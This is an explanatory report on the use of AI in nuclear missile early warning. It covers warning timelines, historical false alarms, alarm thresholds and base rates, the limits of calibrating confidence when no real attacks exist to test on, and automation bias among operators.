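# Catching false alarms and missed detections in AI-assisted nuclear early warning

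## How missile warning works and what AI does in it

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile attack and telling national leaders while they still have time to act. Satellites and radars watch for launches, computers sort the sensor data, and crews in command centres judge whether a launch is an attack. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the wider system a government also uses to plan nuclear operations and pass orders to its forces.

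Crews in the missile warning chain are there partly to catch the machines' mistakes. Software has done much of the sorting since the Cold War, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now taking over more of it. Crews who come to rely on AI may check less carefully for its errors. Guarding against that starts with knowing how a warning travels, how long each step takes and who makes each judgement. Most of what follows describes the American system, because the United States has published more about this than other nuclear states have.

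### From the satellite to the president

The first sign of a long-range missile launch is heat from the engines, which burn for the first few minutes of flight and produce a plume that infrared satellites can detect from orbit. The United States began detecting launches this way in the 1970s with its Defense Support Program satellites and later added the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Albon (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, that the Space Force had retired the last two of the older satellites. The Space Force is now preparing to field a new warning architecture.

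Next, ground radars bounce radio waves off the missile, so they can follow it after its engines stop. Their antennas stay still and steer the beam electronically, which lets one radar search the horizon and track many objects at once. The radars can check the satellites' detections because they rely on different physics. Under a rule called dual phenomenology, the United States requires detections from both before it treats an attack as confirmed.

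Software processes the sensor data before it reaches the crews. Satellite processing compares each heat source with the signatures of known missiles, and radar computers work out where an object came from and where it will land. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes how this worked under a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces. A control station in Colorado combined the satellite data into event reports. It sent reports of strategic attack over one network and reports of shorter-range missiles, which threaten troops and allies abroad, over another. Both kinds of report relied on the same satellites and ground stations, so a fault in one satellite or station could affect both.

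The event reports go to crews at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attack on North America, and at other command posts. In the 1980s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites while the Pentagon opened a conference call. The director then told everyone on the call whether the launch threatened North America. The analysts also weigh the international situation, because a report of a mass attack deserves more suspicion on a quiet day than in the middle of a war.

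That call was the lowest of three levels. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report, set them out:

- A missile display conference brings together the duty officers at the command posts to evaluate what the sensors have picked up.
- A threat assessment conference adds senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts first steps to protect the forces, for example getting command aircraft ready to take off.
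- A missile attack conference brings in the president.

Conferences were much rarer at each higher level. From January 1979 through June 1980, the duty officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four threat assessment conferences met in 1979 and 1980, and no missile attack conference had ever met by October 1980.

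The president would hear from military advisers in an emergency conference, but only the president can order a launch (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The procedure does not require the president to order one. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) write that leaders can go back and forth between assessing the situation and considering options, and can decide to wait. They object to the common picture of a conveyor belt from warning to launch.

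### The minutes available

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline for a Russian intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) attack on the United States. Blair was a former missile launch officer who criticized fast launch procedures.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the plume and send the data to several command centres at once |
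| By 4 | Warning crews report their confidence that missiles threaten North America: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and bring in whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the options for a response |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and crews confirm the attack |
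| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The president chooses, proves their identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20 to 27 | Launch crews authenticate the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

On this schedule the president has about seven minutes to think. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) gives a figure of potentially less than 20 minutes, counted from the detection of a launch. The president hears of the attack and receives a first briefing before the radars have detected anything. The two-sensor rule applies only to the confirmed assessment, so the first call can go out on satellite data alone. Blair adds that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the conference in time, both in exercises and in real events.

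A missile from a nearby submarine leaves much less time, but the official accounts are vague about how much. Hart and Goldwater wrote only that the flight "could be short". Over short distances, a missile on the most fuel-efficient path flies for roughly √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the range in metres and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a submarine 2,000 kilometres away, that gives a little under 11 minutes, or about 12 after allowing for the curve of the Earth. From 1,000 kilometres, the flight takes about 8 minutes.

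A 12-minute flight leaves very little time for the steps in Blair's schedule. Satellites would detect the launch in the first minute or so, and the coastal radars would detect the missile within minutes, sooner than the northern radars can detect an ICBM. If the crews took until minute four to report and the president's briefing ended at minute ten, two minutes would remain, and sending an order takes about three. The staff would have to shorten or skip steps, or the first warheads would land before any order went out. Hart and Goldwater assumed that such missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, and that the country would then depend on whatever survived, mostly aircraft already in the air.

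A president can choose to absorb the attack and retaliate later, since American missile submarines at sea would survive it. The pressure to decide quickly comes mainly from the land-based missiles, which cannot move out of the way, and from the fear of losing contact with the forces. To keep the option of firing before the warheads land, known as launch under attack, the president must decide within these minutes.

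### Two questions and the ways to get them wrong

A warning crew has to decide whether an event is a missile launch and whether it is an attack on their country. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction calls the first task "detection", which means picking out a real event from known satellites and from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. It calls the second "discrimination", which means separating events that threaten the United States and its interests from those that do not. The third task, "notification", is passing the results to the command centres.

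Whether something is a missile depends mostly on physical evidence, such as how hot it burns, how fast it climbs and what path it follows. Whether it is an attack depends on where it is heading, how many others are flying and what is going on in the world. Countries test missiles and launch satellites all the time, so when the correct answer to the first question is "yes", the answer to the second is usually "no".

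The four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 show both kinds of problem. In October 1979 a radar picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and an impact. In November 1979 someone inadvertently fed simulated data into NORAD's computers, which then showed a mass raid. In June 1980 a faulty chip in a communications device put false missile counts on the screens. All three were errors on the first question, because nobody had launched anything. The March 1980 conference followed a real launch of four Soviet submarine missiles in a training exercise. The system detected the launches correctly, but one missile produced an unusual "threat fan", the area where a missile might come down, so it was unclear where that missile was going.

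The answer to one question can also correct the answer to the other. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Messmer (2025) recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report partly because an attack with only five missiles made little sense. He also knew that the system was new and relatively untested. The system had actually mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles.

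Three terms describe the errors:

- A *false positive*, or false alarm, is a report of an attack or launch that is not happening.
- A *false negative*, or missed detection, is a real attack or launch that the system does not report.
- An *unnoticed error* is either of these when the people responsible do not recognise it in time to act on it.

False positives are routine, and most do no harm because a crew dismisses them. A false negative is harder to notice because nothing appears on the screen for anyone to check. STRATCOM's instruction for its regional warning network defines a "false report" as one that an operator *released* although the event did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release. An alarm that the software raised and the operator rejected does not count. The instruction calls a qualifying launch that the operator fails to report a "mission failure". Figures based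 on these definitions therefore measure the errors of the crew and the software together, not how often the software alone was wrong.

### What software does now and what is planned

Missile warning has long been automated. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater already thought the task impossible without computers. The U.S. Space Force's *Upgraded Early Warning Radars*, current as of October 2020, describes the operation of today's main warning radars as "semi-automatic". Computers track objects and calculate launch and impact points, and trained crews serve as "a final check of the validity of warnings". The Space Force plans to convert eight older warning and surveillance radars from analogue to digital, replacing equipment from the antennas to the data processors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force to Overhaul Key Early Warning, Surveillance Radars Around the World*.

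Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of having programmers write them, first appears in the public record of missile warning in a project to reduce false missile tracks. According to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), a Space Force release, the project was needed because personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The new software would examine dozens of features of each track, including its motion, speed and altitude, and sort real from false as the data came in. In a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, it cut the false ones by 80 per cent without discarding any real event. At the published rates, that would reduce the monthly load from about 6,500 tracks to about 1,300.

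The claim that the trial lost no real events should be treated with caution, because the release does not give the number of real tracks in the trial. If the sample had the same mix as daily operations, it held only about 80. Software that wrongly discarded two or three real missiles in every hundred would still often lose none out of 80. The published counts also do not fit together well. One real event per 1,200 false alarms works out at five or six real events a month, while Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a single quiet shift at the satellite control base. The two counts probably cover different things, but no public information explains the difference.

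John Stengel, the executive in charge of the software at its contractor, Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that more sensitive sensors also produce more false tracks, so operators need more help. The software compares each object with profiles of known missiles, and the company has to add new profiles as other countries change their weapons. Stengel also said that the software would still show doubtful tracks to a human operator, who would decide. The Space Force release had described a different design, one that reduces the false events "presented to operators". If the software only labels a track as doubtful, a person can still overrule it. If it removes the track from the screen and the track was a real missile, the result is a false negative that nobody sees. Delivery was planned for early 2025, but there is no public confirmation that crews now use the software. *Before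 the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written in November 2025, still described benefits that would follow "if successful".

The most ambitious recent plan comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the military. In September 2026 it asked companies for proposals for a Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. This software would combine satellite imagery, radar feeds, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It should show new data within five seconds of arrival, preferably two. Each output should come with a confidence score, a record of its data sources and an explanation of the reasoning behind it.

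The track software helps to decide whether something is a missile. The innovation unit also wants its system to assign events to "specific threat actors" and predict how threats will behave, which brings it closer to judging whether an event is an attack. Under the request, an analyst could decide on each alert, a human could supervise and step in when needed, or the alerts could feed automated workflows. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) discusses the plan in the context of missile defence, where operators have only moments to decide how to use scarce interceptors. The request does not mention nuclear warning, but a threat picture that draws on the same radars and satellites could easily end up in a nuclear warning centre, and inspectors should ask whether it has.

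### What is secret

Much of the information needed to judge these systems from outside is not public. In a 2011 instruction, STRATCOM blacked out the ten measures it used to judge the performance of its regional warning network and the procedure for keeping warnings flowing if both main processing sites fail. Newer rules may have replaced that instruction. Hayes found no current public figures on how many events the system detects and dismisses to compare with those from the early 1980s. Hayes assumes that AI applications of some kind now supplement the system, but cites no document that names them. The false-alarm and miss rates of any machine-learning software in service are not public.

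Russia and China are even harder to assess. Hayes published the analysis in the hope that other nuclear states would begin to reveal their warning procedures, and notes that those states do not even share a common vocabulary with the United States. Governments' public statements concern nuclear launch decisions instead. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of those decisions, and Britain and France have also promised to keep them under human control. None of these promises limits the use of AI in detecting an attack.

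### What people expect of AI

Supporters expect AI to reduce both false alarms and missed detections and to give leaders more time. Software can go through more data than a crew can and does not get tired, and with fewer false tracks on the screen, analysts can spend longer on the ones that matter. Agahi also suggests using AI to compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to spot odd patterns in sensor readings that point to a broken sensor. A program watching only the sensors would have missed the bad chip of June 1980, which was in a communications device downstream of them. In Blair's schedule, the satellite data arrive at minute one and the crews report by minute four, so instant and perfect assessment would save at most three minutes. That would still be a large improvement on the seven minutes the president has now.

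Critics expect AI to introduce errors that people will not catch. Messmer points out that it is hard to trace how a neural network (a kind of machine learning that finds its own patterns in data) reached its answer, and that an operator may have neither the time nor the information to challenge it. There is also very little data from real nuclear crises to train on, so a system may do well on ordinary days and fail in a crisis. Higgins adds that people who work with AI often come to rely on it too much (automation bias), and that governments might use faster warning to react sooner instead of to think longer. Defenders of the present system can point to Chambers and colleagues, who report that people correctly identified every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons. But some of those errors were easy to recognise. In June 1980 the numbers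 on the screens changed at random and differed between command posts, which helped the crews see within minutes that they were false. Software trained to recognise attacks could produce a false warning that closely resembles a real attack.

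## Setting the alarm threshold and working out what an alarm means

A warning system has to raise an alarm or stay silent based on uncertain evidence. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals, describes how to choose the amount of evidence that triggers an alarm. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an alarm is real. Both need figures that nobody can measure for nuclear attack, so a warning centre should know which of its numbers are based on judgement rather than counting.

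### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose software gives every event a score for how closely it resembles an attack. Harmless events, called noise in the theory, mostly score low, while attacks, called the signal, mostly score high. The scores overlap because some harmless events look a lot like missiles and some missiles register only weakly. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the overlap with pressure in the eye, a sign of glaucoma. In its example, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either.

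The threshold is the score at which the system raises an alarm. Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold:

- The *hit rate* is the share of attacks that score above the threshold. The remaining attacks are missed detections.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless events that score above it. It is easy to confuse this with the share of alarms that are false, which can be vastly higher.

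Lowering the alarm threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. In an example from breast cancer screening, Swets and colleagues compare two thresholds for ordering more tests. If doctors act when the estimated probability of cancer reaches 5 per cent, they catch 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they act at 2 per cent, they catch 95 cancers and wrongly flag 50 healthy women.

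Only a better detector can reduce both errors at once, because it moves the two groups of scores further apart. In the standard version of the theory, the scores in each group follow a bell curve. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called *d′* and measures how well the detector separates the groups. Swets and colleagues describe a trial in which six general radiologists read 118 breast X-ray cases unaided, then read them again months later with a checklist and a computed probability of cancer. With these aids, they found 80 of every 100 cancers instead of 67, at the same false alarm rate of 20 per cent. With a stricter threshold, they could instead have kept the old hit rate and cut false alarms from 20 to 8 per cent.

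*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the hope that AI will do the same for nuclear warning. For that to happen, the AI must separate attacks from harmless events better than current software does. A drop in false alarms isn't enough to show this, because raising the threshold also reduces them.

*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains how to tell whether people who watch for rare targets have become worse at telling targets from noise or only more cautious. They miss more targets in both cases, but false alarms rise if they have become worse at the task and fall if they have only become more cautious. The method fails when false alarms are close to zero from the start, because they have no room to fall. An inspector should therefore ask for the hit rate and the false alarm rate at the same threshold, and for the number of real events used to calculate the hit rate.

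### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold depends on how common attacks are and on how much each error costs. Let p be the probability that any one event is an attack, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed attack, each compared with getting the answer right. The *likelihood ratio* of a score is the probability of seeing that score in an attack, divided by the probability of seeing it in a harmless event. Raising the alarm has the lower expected cost when

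likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [C_FA / C_miss]

The rule comes from comparing the expected costs of staying silent and raising the alarm. The expected cost of staying silent is C_miss times the probability that the event is an attack, and the expected cost of raising the alarm is C_FA times the probability that it is not. Rearranging this comparison gives the formula. Swets and colleagues write it with the benefits of correct answers listed separately. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, find the same optimum by calculating the average payoff at every possible threshold and choosing the threshold where it is highest.

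When attacks are very rare, the first bracket is very large, so the threshold should be strict. If one event in 10 million is an attack and the two errors are equally bad, the evidence must be at least 10 million times as probable in an attack as in a harmless event. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the evidence need only be 10,000 times as probable.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm sets off. A call between duty officers takes a few minutes. A nuclear launch in response to a false alarm would start a war, and could do as much harm as a missed attack or more. One threshold cannot suit both, and Swets and colleagues suggest setting two or three when the possible responses are increasingly serious. The American conference system works this way. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the staff held roughly one threat assessment conference for every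 thousand display conferences.

Some false alarms also do more harm than others. Lynn and colleagues use the example of a commuter who looks at the sky to decide whether to cycle, and who may meet either light rain or a downpour. In their calculation, rain that is much worse than average moves the best threshold by a different amount than rain that is much milder. Most false alarms in a warning centre do little harm, but one during a war scare could be catastrophic. A centre that bases its threshold on the harm from a typical false alarm will therefore set it too low.

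People tend to adjust thresholds too little when they do it by feel. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues asked 72 engineering students to set the threshold of a machine that flagged faulty products. The students knew how common faults were and the penalty for each kind of error. When the penalties changed so that false alarms became the more heavily penalized error, the best threshold rose by 1.7 units on the experiment's scale, but the students raised theirs by less than 0.5.

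Some students could also see how likely an alarm was to be right at each threshold. These students came close to the best adjustment for the fault rate but reacted too little to the costs. Faults in the experiment affected 15 or 85 per cent of products, so the results may not carry over to events as rare as an attack. The results are still a good reason for a warning centre to calculate its thresholds and write down how much harm it assumes false alarms and missed attacks would do, so that others can challenge those assumptions.

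### What an alarm means

Once an alarm sounds, the crew needs to know how likely it is to be real. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

P(attack, given an alarm) = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The starting probability p is called the *prior*. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies this approach to the American warning system, treating probability as a degree of belief that signals from imperfect sensors raise or lower.

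What an alarm means depends heavily on the prior probability of an attack. In an invented example, a warning centre examines 1,000 ambiguous events a year, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of being an attack. The detector catches 99.9 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless events, or about one false alarm a year.

In 10,000 years, this centre would assess ten million events. About one would be an attack, which the detector would almost certainly catch, and about 10,000 would be false alarms. So about one alarm in 10,000 would be real. A commander who hears that the system is "99.9 per cent accurate" could easily think an alarm is 99.9 per cent certain to be real.

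Now suppose a crisis raises the prior to 1 in 10,000. Every 10,000 events would include about one attack and ten false alarms, so an alarm would be real about one time in eleven, or 9 per cent. If engineers also cut the false alarm rate tenfold without missing any more attacks, there would be one false alarm for each real alarm.

| Situation | Prior | False alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real | False alarms at 1,000 events a year |
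|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 a year |
| Crisis | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | About 9% | 1 a year |
| Quiet period, better detector | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | About 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 years |
| Crisis, better detector | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | About 50% | 1 in 10 years |

Even with the better detector, an alarm during the crisis has only about a 50% chance of being real. Crews would also see a false alarm only once in ten years, so they would get little practice in doubting one. A second sensor with independent errors would change the odds again.

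*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this problem the "base-rate trap". The paper studies systems that flag suspects in large populations, and argues that a flag becomes meaningless when the expected number of false flags far exceeds the expected number of true ones. The centre in the quiet-period example meets that condition, since it expects one false alarm a year and 0.0001 true ones. But "meaningless" goes too far for a warning centre, because the alarm raises the estimated probability of an attack about a thousandfold. That justifies a quick check, though nothing close to a launch.

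The example also shows that the right threshold depends on what the alarm is for. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the example's threshold lies midway between them, where the likelihood ratio is 1. By the formula, that threshold is best in a quiet period only if a missed attack is about 10 million times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be reasonable when a false alarm leads only to a phone call. If the two errors were equally bad, the best threshold would be much stricter, and the detector would miss about a third of attacks and raise only about six false alarms per billion harmless events.

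### Where the prior comes from

Nobody has measured the probability that an ambiguous event is a nuclear attack. No such attack has happened since these warning systems came into service, so the record can only set an upper limit. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in n independent trials, its probability is very likely below 3/n. At the 1979–80 rate of about 2,600 display conferences a year, 40 years would give some 100,000 events without an attack, which puts the probability below about 1 in 34,000. If the prior were that high, an alarm from the detector in the example would be real about 3 per cent of the time instead of 0.01 per cent, and the record fits both figures equally well.

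In a crisis, the prior probability of an attack comes from intelligence and political judgement, which can also be wrong. Blair described a Cold War practice at NORAD that in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and intelligence about the other side's intentions. Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence report of an attack. If intelligence had suggested hostile intentions during a tense week, a single faulty sensor could therefore have led to a high-confidence false report.

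Tension makes an attack more likely, so the staff were right to take it into account, but they wrongly treated it as confirmation of the event on the screen. In the invented crisis, the probability of an attack given tension and one alarm is 9 per cent. Staff can avoid this mistake by writing down the prior before an alarm arrives, then showing how this probability changes if the prior is ten times higher or lower.

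### Why nobody can check a model's confidence about attacks

A yes-or-no alarm doesn't show how far an event scored above the threshold, and an event that barely crosses it is much weaker evidence than one far above it. In the bell-curve version of the example, where d′ is about 6.2, each extra standard deviation in the score multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 480. A confidence score with each output, which the Defense Innovation Unit has requested for its new threat software, could therefore help crews a great deal if they had grounds to trust it.

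The usual test of a confidence score is calibration. If a model rates many events as 90 per cent likely to be real, about 90 per cent of them should be. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* tests this on software meant for a hospital alarm that sounds when a patient gets out of bed. The researchers had 7,978 short segments of data from wearable sensors, about 170 of them real bed exits. In the top tenth of the confidence scale, the model gave an average probability of 98.5 per cent, and 99.3 per cent of those cases were real.

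They could also measure the detection rate and the false alarm rate at each threshold. An alarm set to sound at a stated probability of 20 per cent caught 94.1 per cent of the exits and gave four false alarms an hour. At 70 per cent it caught 87.0 per cent and gave 0.7 false alarms an hour. Few cases fell in the middle of the confidence scale, so even this study provided little evidence about stated probabilities around 50 per cent.

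Missile warning staff can run the same test on whether an event is a missile launch, because launches are common and analysts usually learn afterwards what an event was, but they cannot run it on whether a launch is a nuclear attack, because they have no attacks to count. By the same rule of thumb, showing that a detector misses fewer than one attack in a thousand would take about 3,000 real attacks without a miss. A high confidence score for "missile" may therefore be based on a long record, while an equally high score for "attack" from the same program is based on simulations. If a display merges the two scores into one number, staff cannot see this difference.

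*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the shortage of data from nuclear crises is a common concern among experts. Developers can simulate as many attacks as they like, but the simulations rely on the developers' assumptions about how an enemy would attack. If training and testing use the same assumptions, a high test score shows mainly that the software has learned the simulation. In November 1979, a simulated raid appeared on NORAD's screens, and software trained on similar simulations would probably have rated it as a near-certain attack.

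A model's stated confidence also depends on the mix of cases in its training data. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and harmless events, and it learns this mix perfectly. If it then reports an attack with 99.9 per cent confidence, that figure is right only if half of all events are attacks. With a prior of 1 in 10 million, the same evidence gives a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Developers can correct for this if they know the real prior, but for nuclear attack they have to estimate it. An inspector should ask what share of the training cases were attacks and whether anyone has adjusted the stated confidence to match real conditions.

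### Unfamiliar events and overconfident outputs

Even a well-calibrated model can misclassify events unlike anything in its training data. A model with only two categories, "attack" and "harmless", has to put every event into one of them, and may do so with great confidence. In the bell-curve example, a score three standard deviations above the threshold gives a likelihood ratio of more than 100 million. The calculation assumes that the curves keep their shape far out in the tails, where developers have the least data. If a new kind of sensor fault or reflection scored that high, the model would report a near-certain attack, and it would classify a real attack as harmless with the same confidence if the attack took an unexpected form and scored low.

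Higgins warns that AI warning systems might "draw false conclusions that appear accurate", but reports no test of this. Su and colleagues consider the danger greatest when a system is immature or undertested. They cite the Soviet false alarm of 1983 as an example, though it came from a partly automated system that did not use modern machine learning. They also quote the Chinese researcher Lu Chuanying, who worries that in an emergency people may doubt the decisions of a system whose workings they cannot see. An opaque system could therefore lead people to reject a correct warning as well as accept a false one.

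Tests on real but unusual events, such as new rocket types, failed launches and rare lighting conditions, will reveal some of these failures. Testers can leave whole categories of event out of training and then check whether the model's confidence drops on them. Good results would show that the model works well on those unfamiliar events, but not how it would behave in a real attack. Its stated confidence about attacks should therefore count as an untested estimate, however well it performs on launches.

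### Which error governments fear more

The threshold formula needs the ratio of the harms from the two errors, and governments may disagree about that ratio. The best-known evidence that China and the United States differ comes from Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018), which reports a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy in military systems. According to Richter and Tom's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, first published in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, the Chinese authors mainly sought ways to prevent false negatives, unlike US military analysts.

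That finding is weaker evidence about nuclear warning than it may seem. The writings came from many technical institutes, including ones for armoured vehicles and fibre optics, and their authors do not set nuclear policy. Richter and Tom cite no similar count of American writings. "False negative" also had a broad meaning in this work, covering more than a detector that misses a missile launch. Asked about the term in *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy* (Gady, 2018), Saalman described a fear of failing to anticipate an attack and respond in time, including an attack that used a new technology or precision weapons.

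A country with a small nuclear force could reasonably have a greater fear of missed attacks, because a surprise attack could destroy most of its weapons and leave it unable to retaliate. The United States, by contrast, could still strike back with its submarines after a missed warning. Governments can therefore make a missed warning less harmful relative to a false alarm by fielding weapons that can survive an attack, which allows a stricter alarm threshold.

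Richter and Tom cite further signs that Chinese planners put speed first. A 2020 military textbook stresses rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert, but contains very little about false alarms. More recently, a director at the missile force's equipment research academy won praise for removing security measures that had slowed command and control.

The same analysis shows that Chinese experts worry about false alarms. A 2021 article in the military newspaper *PLA Daily* cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them, and another group proposed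 combining several radar scans to reduce false alarms. Saalman told Gady that Chinese planners recognise the danger of a false positive, especially one that begins with false information entering their systems.

Richter and Tom conclude that China probably prefers technical remedies for false alarms to political or procedural ones that would slow its response. China could have this preference and still care about false alarms, because a better detector can reduce them without missing more attacks or adding delay, while a procedural check takes minutes that Chinese planners may feel they cannot spare. But a better detector would still be hard to calibrate, because China, like the United States, has no real attacks to test it on. Richter and Tom also stress that secrecy makes it hard to judge with high confidence what checks China requires before using nuclear weapons.

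With a very good detector, a disagreement about the relative harm of missed attacks and false alarms has a limited effect on the threshold. Suppose two governments use the detector from the invented example, and one gives a missed attack ten times as much weight, relative to a false alarm, as the other does. Under the formula, that government's threshold would be about 0.4 standard deviations lower. It would have a little over three false alarms a year instead of one, and would miss about one attack in 3,700 instead of one in 1,000. With a poorer detector, the same disagreement would move the threshold further, because the scores with and without an attack overlap more and a given change in the score provides less evidence.

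## Judging how far to trust the detector

A crew can work out in advance how often an alarm should be real, but when one sounds, people also go by how much they trust the machine. *Automation bias* means relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants, even against other evidence. It leads to two kinds of error:

- A *commission error* is acting on a wrong output of the machine. A crew would make one by reporting an attack that the software had flagged, although the radars showed nothing.
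- An *omission error* is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. A crew would make one by disregarding a missile on the radar because the software had not flagged it.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite fault: rejecting a machine's advice although its record warrants following it.

The US military has experience of both trusting an automated system too much and trusting it too little. In Iraq in 2003, crews of Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as threats, killing three people. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites a later analysis that blamed unwarranted trust in the system and training that put too little weight on checking it. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the ship's combat system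 had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that following a wrong output is a sign of automation bias only if the operator had contradicting evidence within practical reach, given their expertise and workload. If a warning officer had two minutes and nothing but the software's output, the fault lies with the centre's procedures. Incident reviewers should therefore find out what else the crew could have checked and how long that would have taken.

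### How a good detector becomes over-trusted

Over-trust can grow out of good performance:

1. The detector is right many times in a row, and the crew comes to expect it to be right.
2. Checking takes effort and almost never turns anything up, so the crew checks less.
3. With less checking, the crew notices fewer of the errors that the detector still makes.
4. The detector now appears more reliable than it is, so the crew trusts it more and checks even less.

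Suppose a detector wrongly classifies 1 per cent of the 1,000 events it handles each year. A crew that checks every event will find about ten errors, while a crew that checks a randomly chosen fifth will find about two. If the second crew assumes that all the unchecked outputs were right, the detector will seem to be wrong only 0.2 per cent of the time. Dividing the two errors by the 200 events checked gives the true figure of 1 per cent, so a centre should record how many outputs its crews check.

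An experiment with radiologists shows that people can follow a system that has started well even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. All the radiologists saw the opening run of correct suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from it.

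There is also evidence that people check less when they have an automated aid. In an experiment with prescribing software, 120 final-year medical students wrote simulated prescriptions with and without automated alerts. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in the simpler cases, wrong advice increased omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent, compared with no aid. The students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that would have exposed the bad advice. Correct alerts, however, greatly reduced prescribing errors, according to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*.

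People monitor automation less closely when its reliability is constant than when it varies. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, operators became substantially worse at detecting automation failures after about 20 minutes if the automation's reliability was constant rather than varying. Kahn and colleagues quote a review of research on automation bias, which also found that people made more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation that varied between high and low accuracy. A likely reason is that periods of poor performance remind users to check the system.

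Parasuraman and colleagues found no such difference when monitoring was the operators' only task. But *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), the review that Kahn and colleagues quote, found automation bias in single tasks too, typically when people had to make a diagnosis and the advice was hard to verify. Judging whether a launch is an attack is that kind of task, so a crew with nothing else to do may still trust the detector too much. Lyell and Coiera caution, however, that few studies had reported a statistically significant effect compared with a control group. Watching a screen through a long quiet shift also brings lapses of attention.

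A more accurate detector can leave fewer unnoticed errors even if its users become less careful. Suppose a crew catches 90 of an old detector's 100 errors, so that ten go unnoticed. If a new detector makes ten errors and the crew catches half of them, five go unnoticed. The new detector would leave as many unnoticed errors as the old one only if the crew missed all ten. To tell whether the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of vigilance, a centre has to measure both.

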